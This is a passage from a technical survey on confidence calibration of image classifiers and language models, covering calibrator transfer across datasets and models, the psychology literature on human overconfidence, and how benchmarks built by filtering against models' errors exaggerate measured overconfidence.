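If the selection was random within the right answers and within the wrong ones, this experiment changes only the base rate. A naturally harder set usually differs in other ways too, such as having drawings instead of photographs, so we can't use the experiment to determine how much of a real calibration failure is due to difficulty alone.

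### Blending an easy and a hard calibrator

Without labels for the target questions, a researcher has to estimate their difficulty before matching the calibration set to it. The method of Zou and colleagues, called the adaptive calibrator ensemble, does this in four steps:

1. Fit an "easy" calibrator on the original calibration set.
2. Build a hard set by keeping every image the model got wrong and drawing one correctly classified image at random for every ten wrong ones. For ResNet-152 this leaves 5,885 images, on which its accuracy is 9%. Fit a "hard" calibrator on them.
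3. Run the model on the unlabelled test images, and divide its average confidence there by its average confidence on the original calibration set. Call the result $\alpha$.
4. Mix the logits from the two calibrators:

$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}.$$

If the model is as confident on the test images as on the calibration images, $\alpha$ is 1 and only the easy calibrator counts. With temperature scaling, the mixture is equivalent to a single temperature given by

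$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

For example, if the two temperatures were 1 and 4 and $\alpha$ were 0.64, then $1/T$ would be 0.73 and $T$ about 1.4.

Zou and colleagues tested the blend on ResNet-152 with three calibration methods and six shifted test sets, and it reduced ECE in 15 of the 18 combinations. On black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, it reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.158 to 0.104 and of Spline from 0.196 to 0.069. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, $\alpha$ was 0.99, so the blend changed almost nothing. Batches of 64 unlabelled images were enough, so the method doesn't need the whole test set in advance. But it can overcorrect when the shift is small. The ECE of Spline rose from 0.018 to 0.037 on photographs with the mildest artificial corruption, while it fell from 0.111 to 0.040 on the most heavily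 corrupted photographs.

A bigger weakness is that $\alpha$ measures how confident the model is, not how often it is right. One test set contains photographs that other researchers collected because a similar classifier got them wrong. ResNet-152's raw ECE was 0.509 on these photographs and 0.246 on the sketches, yet $\alpha$ was slightly higher for the photographs (0.68 against 0.64), so the method treated them as the easier set. Blending reduced Spline's ECE on the photographs only from 0.454 to 0.311. Zou and colleagues warn that confidence may be a poor guide to some kinds of shift, such as adversarial attacks.

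The blended calibrator would probably work less well for language models that are confident about everything. A rough calculation from Ma and colleagues' figures puts Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence in its final-answer tokens at about 0.97 on GSMHard and 0.99 on GSM8K. The ratio of the two is 0.98, so the blended calibrator would be almost the same as the GSM8K one, although the model gets far fewer of the GSMHard questions right.

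### Five language models on three sets of arithmetic problems

Ma and colleagues compared sets of word problems that differ naturally in difficulty. They ran five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP. SVAMP was about as easy for the models as GSM8K. The calibration sets had 7,473 questions for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP, and the test sets had 1,319, 400 and 300.

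The table gives the results for one of their confidence scores, the average probability of the final-answer tokens, before and after isotonic regression. In each case, the calibration and test questions come from the same dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.056 |
| | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.064 |
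| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.074 |
| | GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.012 |
| | GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| | GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.077 |

The raw ECE of the two Qwen models is almost exactly their share of wrong answers. This happens when a model's confidence is close to 1 on every question, whether its answer is right or wrong. Their low ECE on GSM8K is therefore little evidence that they can recognise their own mistakes.

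With matching calibration questions, even the worst raw scores became fairly well calibrated. Isotonic regression brought ECE to between 0.003 and 0.077 across the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Temperature scaling did worse in every combination, with ECE between 0.022 and 0.131. All five models needed a higher temperature on GSMHard than on GSM8K (2.37 compared with 1.82 for Llama-3.1-8B), as the loss calculation in the previous section predicts.

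The DeepSeek results call for some caution. Ma and colleagues extracted the answers with a fixed text pattern, but the model was trained to present answers in a different format. They think this mismatch is the main reason its accuracy is lower than other reports suggest. If so, the software marked some correct answers wrong because it failed to read them, and the calibrators learned partly from wrong labels.

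Difficulty can also mislead researchers when they use labelled questions to choose a setting rather than to fit a calibrator. One of the other confidence scores used dropout, which disables random parts of the network on each of several runs. The more the answer-token probabilities vary between runs, the lower the confidence. Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, using 100 labelled questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best rate was 0.10 on GSM8K (ECE 0.159) and 0.20 on GSMHard (ECE 0.141). Swapping the two rates raised the ECE to 0.576 on GSM8K and 0.308 on GSMHard.

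### How many questions a calibrator needs

Ma and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B, drawing the questions at random. They found that 50 questions were enough for a substantial improvement on all three datasets. GSMHard needed the fewest, while GSM8K and SVAMP needed larger sets before the improvement was stable.

Their explanation is that a hard set exposes confident errors sooner. At Llama's error rates, 50 random questions contain about 32 wrong answers on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a stronger model, got only 2.8% of SVAMP wrong, so about a quarter of random samples of 50 SVAMP questions would contain no errors. The figure of 50 therefore shouldn't be applied to more accurate models. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the model's errors, as discussed in a later section. Without reweighting, this would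 create the same mismatch in difficulty that Zou and colleagues measured.

### Moving a calibrator to another dataset or model

Ma and colleagues then fitted calibrators for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one dataset and used them, unchanged, on another dataset or the other model. A negative change in the table means ECE fell relative to the raw scores. They label the last column "Platt", but they used temperature scaling for these answer-token scores.

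| Fitted on | Tested on | Wrong answers in test set | Raw ECE | Change, isotonic | Change, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 65.0% | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 17.6% | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 29.9% | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 6.2% | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 6.2% | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
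| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 17.6% | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 29.9% | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 65.0% | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

ECE has no sign, so these numbers don't directly show whether a calibrator ended up overconfident or underconfident, but the share of wrong answers often reveals which. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident bin can't be off by more than its share of wrong answers. If ECE is greater than the share of wrong answers in the whole test set, some of it must be underconfidence. Confidence also can't fall below 0, so an ECE greater than the share of right answers must include some overconfidence.

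With Llama and isotonic regression, the calibrator fitted on GSMHard had an ECE of 0.355 on GSM8K, where 17.6% of the answers were wrong. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.176 of that error, so at least 0.179 must be underconfidence. If all of it is underconfidence, the calibrator's average confidence was about 0.47 for a model that was right 82% of the time. The calibrator fitted on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.413 on GSMHard, where 35% of the answers were right. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.35 of that error, so at least 0.063 must be overconfidence. Probably nearly all of it is, because this calibrator was fitted on a set where 82% of the answers were right. Its average confidence would then have been about 0.76.

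The final errors are similar in both directions, and the easy-to-hard error is the larger of the two. Ma and colleagues call the transfer strongly asymmetric because, relative to the raw scores, moving from the easy set to the hard one helped and the reverse did harm. This asymmetry comes mostly from the starting points. Llama's raw scores on GSMHard were so overconfident that almost any reduction would have helped, whereas on GSM8K there was much less overconfidence to remove. The GSM8K calibrator improves calibration on the hard questions, but its ECE there is still more than six times that of a calibrator fitted on GSMHard itself (0.064).

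The two failures also have different consequences. If a clinic sent doubtful answers to a doctor, an underconfident calibrator would waste the doctor's time, while an overconfident one would let wrong answers through.

The same pattern holds for Qwen with isotonic regression. The GSMHard calibrator had an ECE of 0.304 on GSM8K. Only 6.2% of the answers were wrong, so it was mostly underconfident. The GSM8K calibrator had an ECE of 0.264 on GSMHard, probably because it was overconfident, although the limits aren't enough to confirm this.

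Temperature scaling on Qwen is the exception. The temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly reduced ECE on GSM8K, from 0.062 to 0.051, though a change this small could be partly noise. The temperature probably did no harm there because Qwen's raw confidence is so close to 1 that even a temperature of 4.48 leaves many scores high. The same undercorrection left an ECE of 0.131 on GSMHard, the largest of all the matched results.

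#### Transfers between models

Calibrators are even less reliable when transferred between models. On GSM8K, applying the temperature fitted for Qwen to Llama gave an ECE of 0.824. Llama's accuracy and the largest gap in any bin were also 0.824, which is possible only if practically every answer had a confidence near 0. The fitted temperature was 3.90 for Qwen but only 1.82 for Llama, so Qwen's temperature apparently flattened Llama's token probabilities so much that the chosen answer had almost no probability left.

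This casts doubt on one apparent success, in which Qwen's GSMHard temperature reduced Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.304. That temperature is even higher, and all the answers again seem to have fallen into one bin. Since accuracy was 35%, the average confidence in that bin must have been about 0.05 or about 0.65, and the GSM8K result makes 0.05 much more likely. If so, the calibrator replaced severe overconfidence with severe underconfidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 0 would also have reduced the ECE greatly, to 0.350.

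The isotonic transfer from Qwen to Llama on GSMHard did much better, with an ECE of 0.095. It may have worked partly by luck, because the same kind of transfer on GSM8K raised ECE to 0.624. Llama's GSM8K calibrator made almost no difference to Qwen.

These results cover two small models and two datasets, and Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the transfers. GSM8K and GSMHard differ in more than difficulty, so some of the error may have other causes. Every question has a single numerical answer that software can check, and results may differ for open-ended replies, whose correctness is a matter of judgement.

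### A calibrator fitted on agreement

In 2026, Zollo and colleagues reported better transfer with the agreement calibrator from the previous section, which can be used without knowing the correct answers. It predicts self-consistency, the probability that a second answer from the model would match the first. Estimating this probability precisely for one question takes many answers, but the calibrator needs only averages over many questions, so two answers per question are enough.

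They tried two kinds of score, the model's token probability and the output of a linear probe. They fitted the probe, a logistic regression on the hidden state of the answer's last token, to predict agreement on half of the calibration questions, and used the other half for the isotonic step. Once everything is fitted, the model needs to produce only one answer per question.

The main tests covered 36 combinations of nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and five maths and question-answering datasets. When calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, the average ECE was 0.197 for raw token probabilities, 0.069 after the agreement calibrator and 0.083 with the probe. A similar two-step method fitted on correctness labels reached 0.051.

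To test performance under shift, they calibrated on some languages and tested on others. They did the same with two maths datasets and with three question-answering datasets. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE).

| Score | New languages | New maths dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability with agreement calibrator | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
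| Probe with agreement calibrator | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Share of 100 further answers that agree | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Zollo and colleagues describe the probe version as reliable under shift. It was the best of the methods that need only one answer, but in maths it was barely better than the raw scores. Changing the dataset roughly doubled its ECE in maths, from 0.046, and increased it by about a third in question answering, from 0.119.

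Agreement labels alone can't explain the better transfer, because the token-probability version used them too and became worse than the raw scores in maths. The two versions differ mainly in the score they use. As the previous section showed, a change in the mix of questions harms calibration only if accuracy at a given score differs between easy and hard questions. The probe may give hard questions lower scores, which would reduce the calibrator's error when the mix changes. Even without a shift, the probe ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than the token version, with an AUROC of 0.685 against 0.647. But this explanation is a guess, and Zollo and colleagues did not test it.

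The comparison with Ma and colleagues is also less direct than it appears. Zollo and colleagues average over transfers in both directions, so a small error in one direction can offset a large one in the other. They didn't choose the shifts to produce a large change in difficulty. Their main comparison under shift has no calibrator fitted on correctness labels, so it doesn't test whether a calibrator fitted on agreement transfers better than one fitted on correctness.

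In practice, the method may not have to transfer at all. Because it needs no labels, a researcher can collect two answers to each of a few hundred target questions and fit the calibrator on those, so the calibration set matches the target questions in difficulty.

The drawback is that a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. By the triangle inequality, the calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for agreement plus the average gap between agreement and accuracy at each confidence level. More calibration questions reduce only the first part. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 times out of 100, a calibrator that predicts agreement perfectly will assign that answer a confidence of 0.9. The gap seems to vary by subject. Even with 100 further answers per question and no shift, the ECE of self-consistency was 0.037 in maths but 0.144 in question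 answering.

### Errors that an average hides

A calibrator can fail on some questions even when the calibration set matches the target questions as a whole. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Its ECE was lower on all subjects combined than on most of them separately, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. In one example, a model's ECE was 0.02 on a mixture of five subjects but 250% higher on virology, the worst of the five. The combined ECE therefore understates the calibration error for someone who uses the model only for virology.

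Li and colleagues trained a second model, LLaMA-7B, to recognise the mixture from a few examples. They built 20,000 training mixtures, such as 80% biology and 20% history, from labelled questions. For each mixture, LLaMA-7B received 20 questions without their answers and learned to predict the main model's precision at ten confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of right answers among those above the threshold. The loss penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, since overestimating precision lets more wrong answers through.

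Subtraction turns a precision curve into ordinary calibration. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8, and 85% of them (85) are right. Of those 100, 60 have a confidence above 0.9, and 95% of them (57) are right. The other 40 answers, with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, include 28 right ones, so their confidence should be 0.70.

They tested the method on 2,000 new mixtures for each dataset. The results below are the average ECE on MMLU.

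| Method | PaLM2-Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 labelled questions from the mixture | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| True precision curve of the mixture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are moderate, and much of the error that better knowledge of the mixture could remove remains. The improvement is clearer for setting a threshold. Li and colleagues looked for the confidence above which 90% of PaLM2-Large's answers would be right. Their method chose a threshold that met this target in 85% of the MMLU mixtures, compared with 64% for a single precision curve built from all the training data.

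Fitting a temperature on 20 labelled questions made calibration worse, but Ma and colleagues found that fitting on 50 helped a lot. The number of questions probably explains only part of the difference. With 20 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.09, which is larger than PaLM2-Large's raw ECE. Llama-3.1-8B's raw ECE on GSMHard was 0.622, so even a rough correction from 50 questions removes most of the error. A small calibration set is useful when the original miscalibration is much larger than the sampling noise, but it can do harm when the model is already close to calibrated.

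The method also has to learn from labelled questions in many subjects before it can work on a new mixture without labels. Most of the test mixtures combined subjects that were already in LLaMA-7B's training data. On XNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Li and colleagues kept ten combinations of genre and language out of training entirely. The method met the 90% target in 74% of mixtures of these combinations, compared with 63% for the single curve. All of these tests used questions with fixed answer options, and even the held-out material was the same task in a new genre or language.

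## Overconfidence produced by filtering the test questions

Suppose a judge, either a person or a model, answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. The judge is perfectly calibrated on these questions. A test writer then keeps all 200 questions the judge got wrong and a random 200 of those it got right. On the new 400-question test, the judge is still 80% confident but gets only 50% right. The judge now looks overconfident by 30 percentage points, although nothing about the judge has changed.

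For the general case, let $k_r$ be the share of right answers that the test writer keeps and $k_w$ the share of wrong ones. If the judge was calibrated before the filtering, the accuracy of answers given with confidence $p$ becomes

$$P(\text{correct} \mid p, \text{kept}) = \frac{p\,k_r}{p\,k_r + (1-p)\,k_w}.$$

The filter multiplies the odds of being right by $k_r/k_w$, which is 1/4 in the example, so odds of 4 to 1 become even odds. This is the base-rate shift from the section on statistics, here caused by the test writer. The same filter would reduce the accuracy of answers given at 60% confidence to 27%, but answers given at 99% would still be right 96% of the time. A calibrated judge makes no errors at 100% confidence, so the filter would have none to keep. The AUROC stays about the same, as it does after any base-rate shift. A calibrator fitted on the filtered test would map 0.8 to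 0.5 and be badly underconfident on the original questions.

A judge can look overconfident when the test writer selects questions based on something the judge's confidence doesn't reflect, such as whether the answer turned out to be wrong. A harder test doesn't have this effect if the judge's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Random samples of general-knowledge questions

Psychologists debated this problem long before anyone tested language models. In a typical experiment, people answered questions with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence was usually higher than the percentage of questions they got right. Many researchers blamed flaws in human reasoning, such as searching memory only for evidence that supported the chosen answer.

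In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attributed overconfidence to the way test questions are selected. In their theory, a person who is asked which of two cities is larger, and doesn't know their populations, relies on a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top German league. When only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was larger in 91% of pairs. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team with about 91% confidence, and will be well calibrated over all such pairs. But if a test writer favors surprising pairs, in which the smaller city has the team, accuracy falls while confidence stays at about 91%, because the cue looks the same in every pair.

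They argued that writers of general-knowledge tests do prefer such questions. A test might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it is Rome), but hardly anyone would ask the same about Berlin and Rome. As far as they knew, no study of confidence had drawn its questions at random from a defined population.

For their first experiment, they took the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The second experiment used 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities, which gave 210 pairs. The table shows the results, along with those of a later review, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000).

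| Study | Questions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, experiment 1 | Selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| | Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, experiment 2 | Selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| | Random pairs of cities | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| Juslin and colleagues, review | Selected, 95 samples | 73% | 64% | 9 |
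| | Representative, 35 samples | 73% | 72% | 1 |

The general-knowledge questions covered many subjects, so the subject matter could have caused the difference. To check this, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that students had found exactly as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge ones. The students were about as overconfident on this subset as on general knowledge. As in the opening example, selecting questions by how often people got them wrong was enough to produce overconfidence, here on a subject on which the students had not been overconfident on average.

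On random pairs of cities, students' underconfidence at the low end of the scale balanced out their overconfidence at the top, on average. When they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time. On the selected questions, they were right only 72.4% of the time when fully confident. If the selection had favored wrong answers equally at every confidence level, the drop in overall accuracy from 71.7% to 52.9% would have lowered the 90.8% figure only to about 81%. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different content, but it suggests that the selected questions were especially likely to produce fully confident errors.

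The students apparently knew that tests tend to be hard. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge set in the first experiment, these estimates were too low by about one question on average, even though the students were overconfident about individual answers. On the random city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine questions in 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge a total score by their experience of earlier tests. Neither warning students about overconfidence nor offering a prize for good performance reduced their overconfidence.

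*Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items* (Koriat, 2017) describes a 1994 study in which Peter Juslin tested the role of the question writer more directly. He asked some participants to choose questions that would be a good test of other people's knowledge. The chosen questions produced strong overconfidence, while a random sample from the same population of questions produced none. *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, also by Koriat, reports that accuracy was 62.8% on the chosen questions and 76.2% on the random ones. So people with no stake in the debate about overconfidence also picked questions that made others look overconfident.

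The review covered studies with two-option general-knowledge questions. Juslin and colleagues counted a sample as representative only if the researchers had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random. Average confidence was 73% for both representative and selected samples, and only accuracy differed. The theory predicts this result if people respond to the same cues in the same way and the cues fail more often on the selected questions.

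### Whether the random samples were just easier

In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the random samples might have removed overconfidence only because their questions were easier. People got 72% of the random city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge ones, and psychologists already knew that overconfidence is greater on hard questions than on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In two-option tests, people tend to be overconfident when they get less than about 75% right and underconfident when they get more.

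Juslin and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains why selected samples of questions produce more overconfidence than representative ones. They matched the 12 representative samples with less than 70% right answers to 29 selected samples of the same accuracy, which averaged 65% in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected samples and 5 for the representative ones. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although the hard representative samples still showed some overconfidence.

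A cleaner test would use two random samples that differ only in difficulty. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports two attempts he had made years earlier. In the first, 56 participants, mostly students in Germany, compared the populations of 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of American ones. He expected the American pairs to be much harder, but participants got 76.0% of them right and 75.7% of the German pairs, so the experiment couldn't test the objection. A colleague suggested that the participants had chosen the American cities they had heard of, which are usually the larger ones.

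In the failed experiment, participants were overconfident by 3.8 points about German cities and underconfident by 3.7 points about American ones, even though both sets were random samples and equally difficult. People's confidence can therefore be several points too high or too low on a representative sample for reasons unrelated to difficulty or filtering.

For the second attempt, Hoffrage drew pairs of people from a list of 286 famous names and asked 100 students two kinds of question. "Who was born earlier?" was fairly easy (73.5% correct), and "Who lived to be older?" was much harder (57.1%). Confidence fell almost as much as accuracy, from 76.8% to 62.3%, so overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easy questions and 5.2 on the hard ones. In the representative samples of the 2000 review, a similar gap in accuracy went with a gap in overconfidence of nearly 9 points, compared with about 2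 points here. The students mostly noticed when a question was hard and lowered their confidence accordingly.

### Random error and the hard-easy effect

Another objection applies to both sides. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error alone can make a judge look overconfident on some questions. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance of being right on every question but reports 65%, 75% or 85% at random. The answers given at 85% are right only 75% of the time, so they look overconfident by 10 points. Those given at 65% look underconfident by the same amount, and the judge's average confidence is exactly right. Noise like this might explain why the fully confident students in Konstanz were right only 90.8% of the time.

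Juslin and colleagues describe two ways that errors like this create a hard-easy effect. The first is that the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so an error can only lower the rating of someone who is certain and can only raise the rating of someone who is guessing. This makes people underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. With the amount of noise that Juslin and colleagues estimated from their own data, it would produce 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

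The second comes from plotting overconfidence against measured accuracy, which is also used to calculate overconfidence. If a judge's true accuracy and confidence are both 75%, luck can still raise the measured accuracy on one test to 80%. That test then looks easier, and the judge looks underconfident. If bad luck lowers the measured accuracy to 70%, the test looks harder and the judge looks overconfident. Researchers can remove this effect by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

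They applied both corrections to 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, a 10-point drop in accuracy was associated with a 6.3-point rise in overconfidence. Correcting for either effect alone reduced the rise to about 4 points, and correcting for both reduced it to 2, which wasn't statistically different from zero. They advise caution about the combined figure because each correction relies on its own assumptions.

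Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, went further and derived when the effect must appear. Let $d$ be the share of right answers on a test and $f$ the average confidence. Across a series of tests, the hard-easy effect means that $d$ and the overconfidence $f-d$ have a negative covariance:

$$\mathrm{cov}(d, f-d) = \mathrm{cov}(d,f) - \mathrm{var}(d) < 0.$$

Tests with lower scores tend to show more overconfidence whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Accuracy nearly always varies more, because each answer is either right or wrong, which adds a lot of random variation. If a perfectly calibrated judge who is always 80% confident takes many 50-question tests, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A test with a score of 74% will look hard and show 6 points of overconfidence, and one with a score of 86%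 will look easy and show 6 points of underconfidence.

Merkle then added random noise to the judge's reports. If $t$ is the true chance of being right on a question, the effect still appears if the variance of the noise is less than the average of $t(1-t)$. That average is 0.167 when the chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and estimates of the noise in real people range from 0.015 to 0.03. The effect would disappear only on a test where the judge was nearly certain of every answer. Merkle concludes that the hard-easy effect is useless as evidence about how people form their confidence, because perfect judges and terrible ones both show it.

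This weakens Griffin and Tversky's objection, which treated the hard-easy effect as a known fact about human judgement that could explain the other results. It also affects the matched comparison, because the 12 hard representative samples are the ones with low scores. Even calibrated people would show some overconfidence on them, so part of the 5 points of overconfidence there may be chance. But chance can't explain the average of 9 points over the 95 selected samples, because good and bad luck would have largely cancelled out if the test writers had chosen questions without regard to whether people get them wrong.

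### Questions that mislead most people

Random sampling may show that people are well calibrated on average, but it reveals little about how they behave on misleading questions, because a random sample contains few of them. Koriat raised this problem in 2018. He separated calibration from discrimination, his term for the ranking that AUROC measures. In his earlier studies, people got nearly 80% right on random questions about the sizes and populations of European countries. The popular answer to questions like these is usually right.

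He compared results from 16 experiments with two-option tasks, which covered general knowledge, geography, the lengths of lines, memory for words and predictions of other people's choices. In 11 of them, he sorted the questions by whether most participants had answered correctly. The other five came from other laboratories, which had set the categories in advance, for example by including sentences designed to cause false memories. In all 16, people were more confident when they were right on ordinary questions, but more confident when they were wrong on misleading ones.

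Koriat suggests that people's confidence in an answer depends on how consistently the cues that come to mind support it. Different people draw on similar cues, so they tend to be more confident in popular answers, whether or not those answers are correct. He concludes that people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones only in the environment they are used to.

The filter in the opening example did not change the AUROC because it dropped right answers at random. A test writer who looks for misleading questions also worsens the ranking, and enough of these questions can push the AUROC below 0.5. Results from a random sample are relevant to someone who will face ordinary questions, but they offer no reassurance to someone who expects trick questions or an adversary.

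Warnings don't help much with such questions. In Koriat's 2017 study, 20 students saw pairs of lines and pairs of shapes, and had to say which pairs would fool most people into choosing the wrong one. They marked 53% of the misleading pairs as deceptive, but also 51% of the ordinary ones. Other participants failed in the same way with general-knowledge questions unless he told them the correct answer. Test writers can easily find misleading questions that test takers can't recognise, perhaps because the writers have the answer key.

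### Benchmarks that filter against models

Makers of language model benchmarks often filter out easy questions on purpose, because a test that every model passes can't separate good models from better ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-level questions, tested submissions on leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. OpenAI collected SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, adversarially against GPT-4's answers. Both are useful for measuring how much models know, but a large calibration error on either is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

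Such a filter affects a model more when the model shares more errors with the models used for filtering. Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the benchmark keeps only those 200. Model B is 80% confident on every question and gets 800 right. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B gets about 160 of the 200 kept questions right and still looks calibrated. But if 120 of B's 200 errors are on questions that A also missed, B gets only 80 of the kept questions right and looks overconfident by 40 points. A's recorded answers to the kept questions are all wrong, so its overconfidence equals its average confidence on them.

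A later model can therefore look better calibrated than the models used in the filtering just because it makes different mistakes. The measured improvement includes both real progress and this filtering effect.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of a pool of 1,000 questions, and a model knows the right answer to 90% of the questions. The model appears to fail all 20 questions with a wrong key and about 98 of the other 980. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the model appears to fail, 20 of the remaining 118, or 17%, have a wrong key. Unless expert reviewers catch them, these errors could make the model look up to 17 percentage points more overconfident than it is, compared with at most 2 points in the original pool.

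ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose their questions differently. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand without using a language model, and the team keeps them private. Their account of how they built the set includes no step that dropped questions because a model had answered them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

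This avoids filtering on the errors of particular models, but it isn't random sampling. The categories are meant to expose different kinds of failure, much as Juslin's participants chose questions to test other people's knowledge. The overall result also depends on each category making up a quarter of the questions. A model that is overconfident about quotations and underconfident about kiosks might look calibrated with this mix but not with another.

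ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 generations, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100 for its answer. The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

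The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is more useful here than the Brier score, which combines ranking with calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial questions and quotations, and slightly underconfident about the unknowable questions. The stronger models usually stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the rate expected from guessing, but were right much more often. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than intended. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got only 28% of the unknowable questions right.

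### Claims about overconfidence that survive filtering

A high calibration error on a filtered benchmark accurately describes a model on similarly filtered questions, but it doesn't establish that the model is overconfident in general. For example, a company might send customers' questions to a cheap model first and pass only the ones it fails to a stronger model. The stronger model's questions are then filtered in roughly the same way as those in Humanity's Last Exam, so a high calibration error on that benchmark is relevant.

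Comparisons of overconfidence between models are more reliable than absolute levels. On the same 200 questions, one model was underconfident throughout and another was severely overconfident in two categories, so the choice of questions can't be the only cause of the difference, though other questions could change its size. On a filtered benchmark, the comparison is fair only if the models' errors overlap about equally with those of the models used for filtering, so a model used for filtering can't be compared fairly with one that wasn't.

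Some overconfidence is too large for filtering to have produced, and knowing how many questions there were before filtering can help detect it. If a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence, it should get about 10 wrong, give or take 3. A filter can remove right answers, but it can't add wrong ones. If the filtered test contains 60 wrong answers from that pool and the answer key is correct, the model was overconfident on the original questions too. The filtered test's accuracy alone can't show this, because it could be the same if the 60 errors came from 10,000 such questions, of which a calibrated model would get about 100 wrong.

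Benchmark makers could allow this check by publishing the size of the original pool and the model's confidence on every question in it. They could also keep a random sample of the rejected questions. In the opening example, the test writer kept a quarter of the questions the model had answered correctly, so counting each of them four times restores the original accuracy of 80%. If the filter had removed all of those questions, no weighting could restore it.

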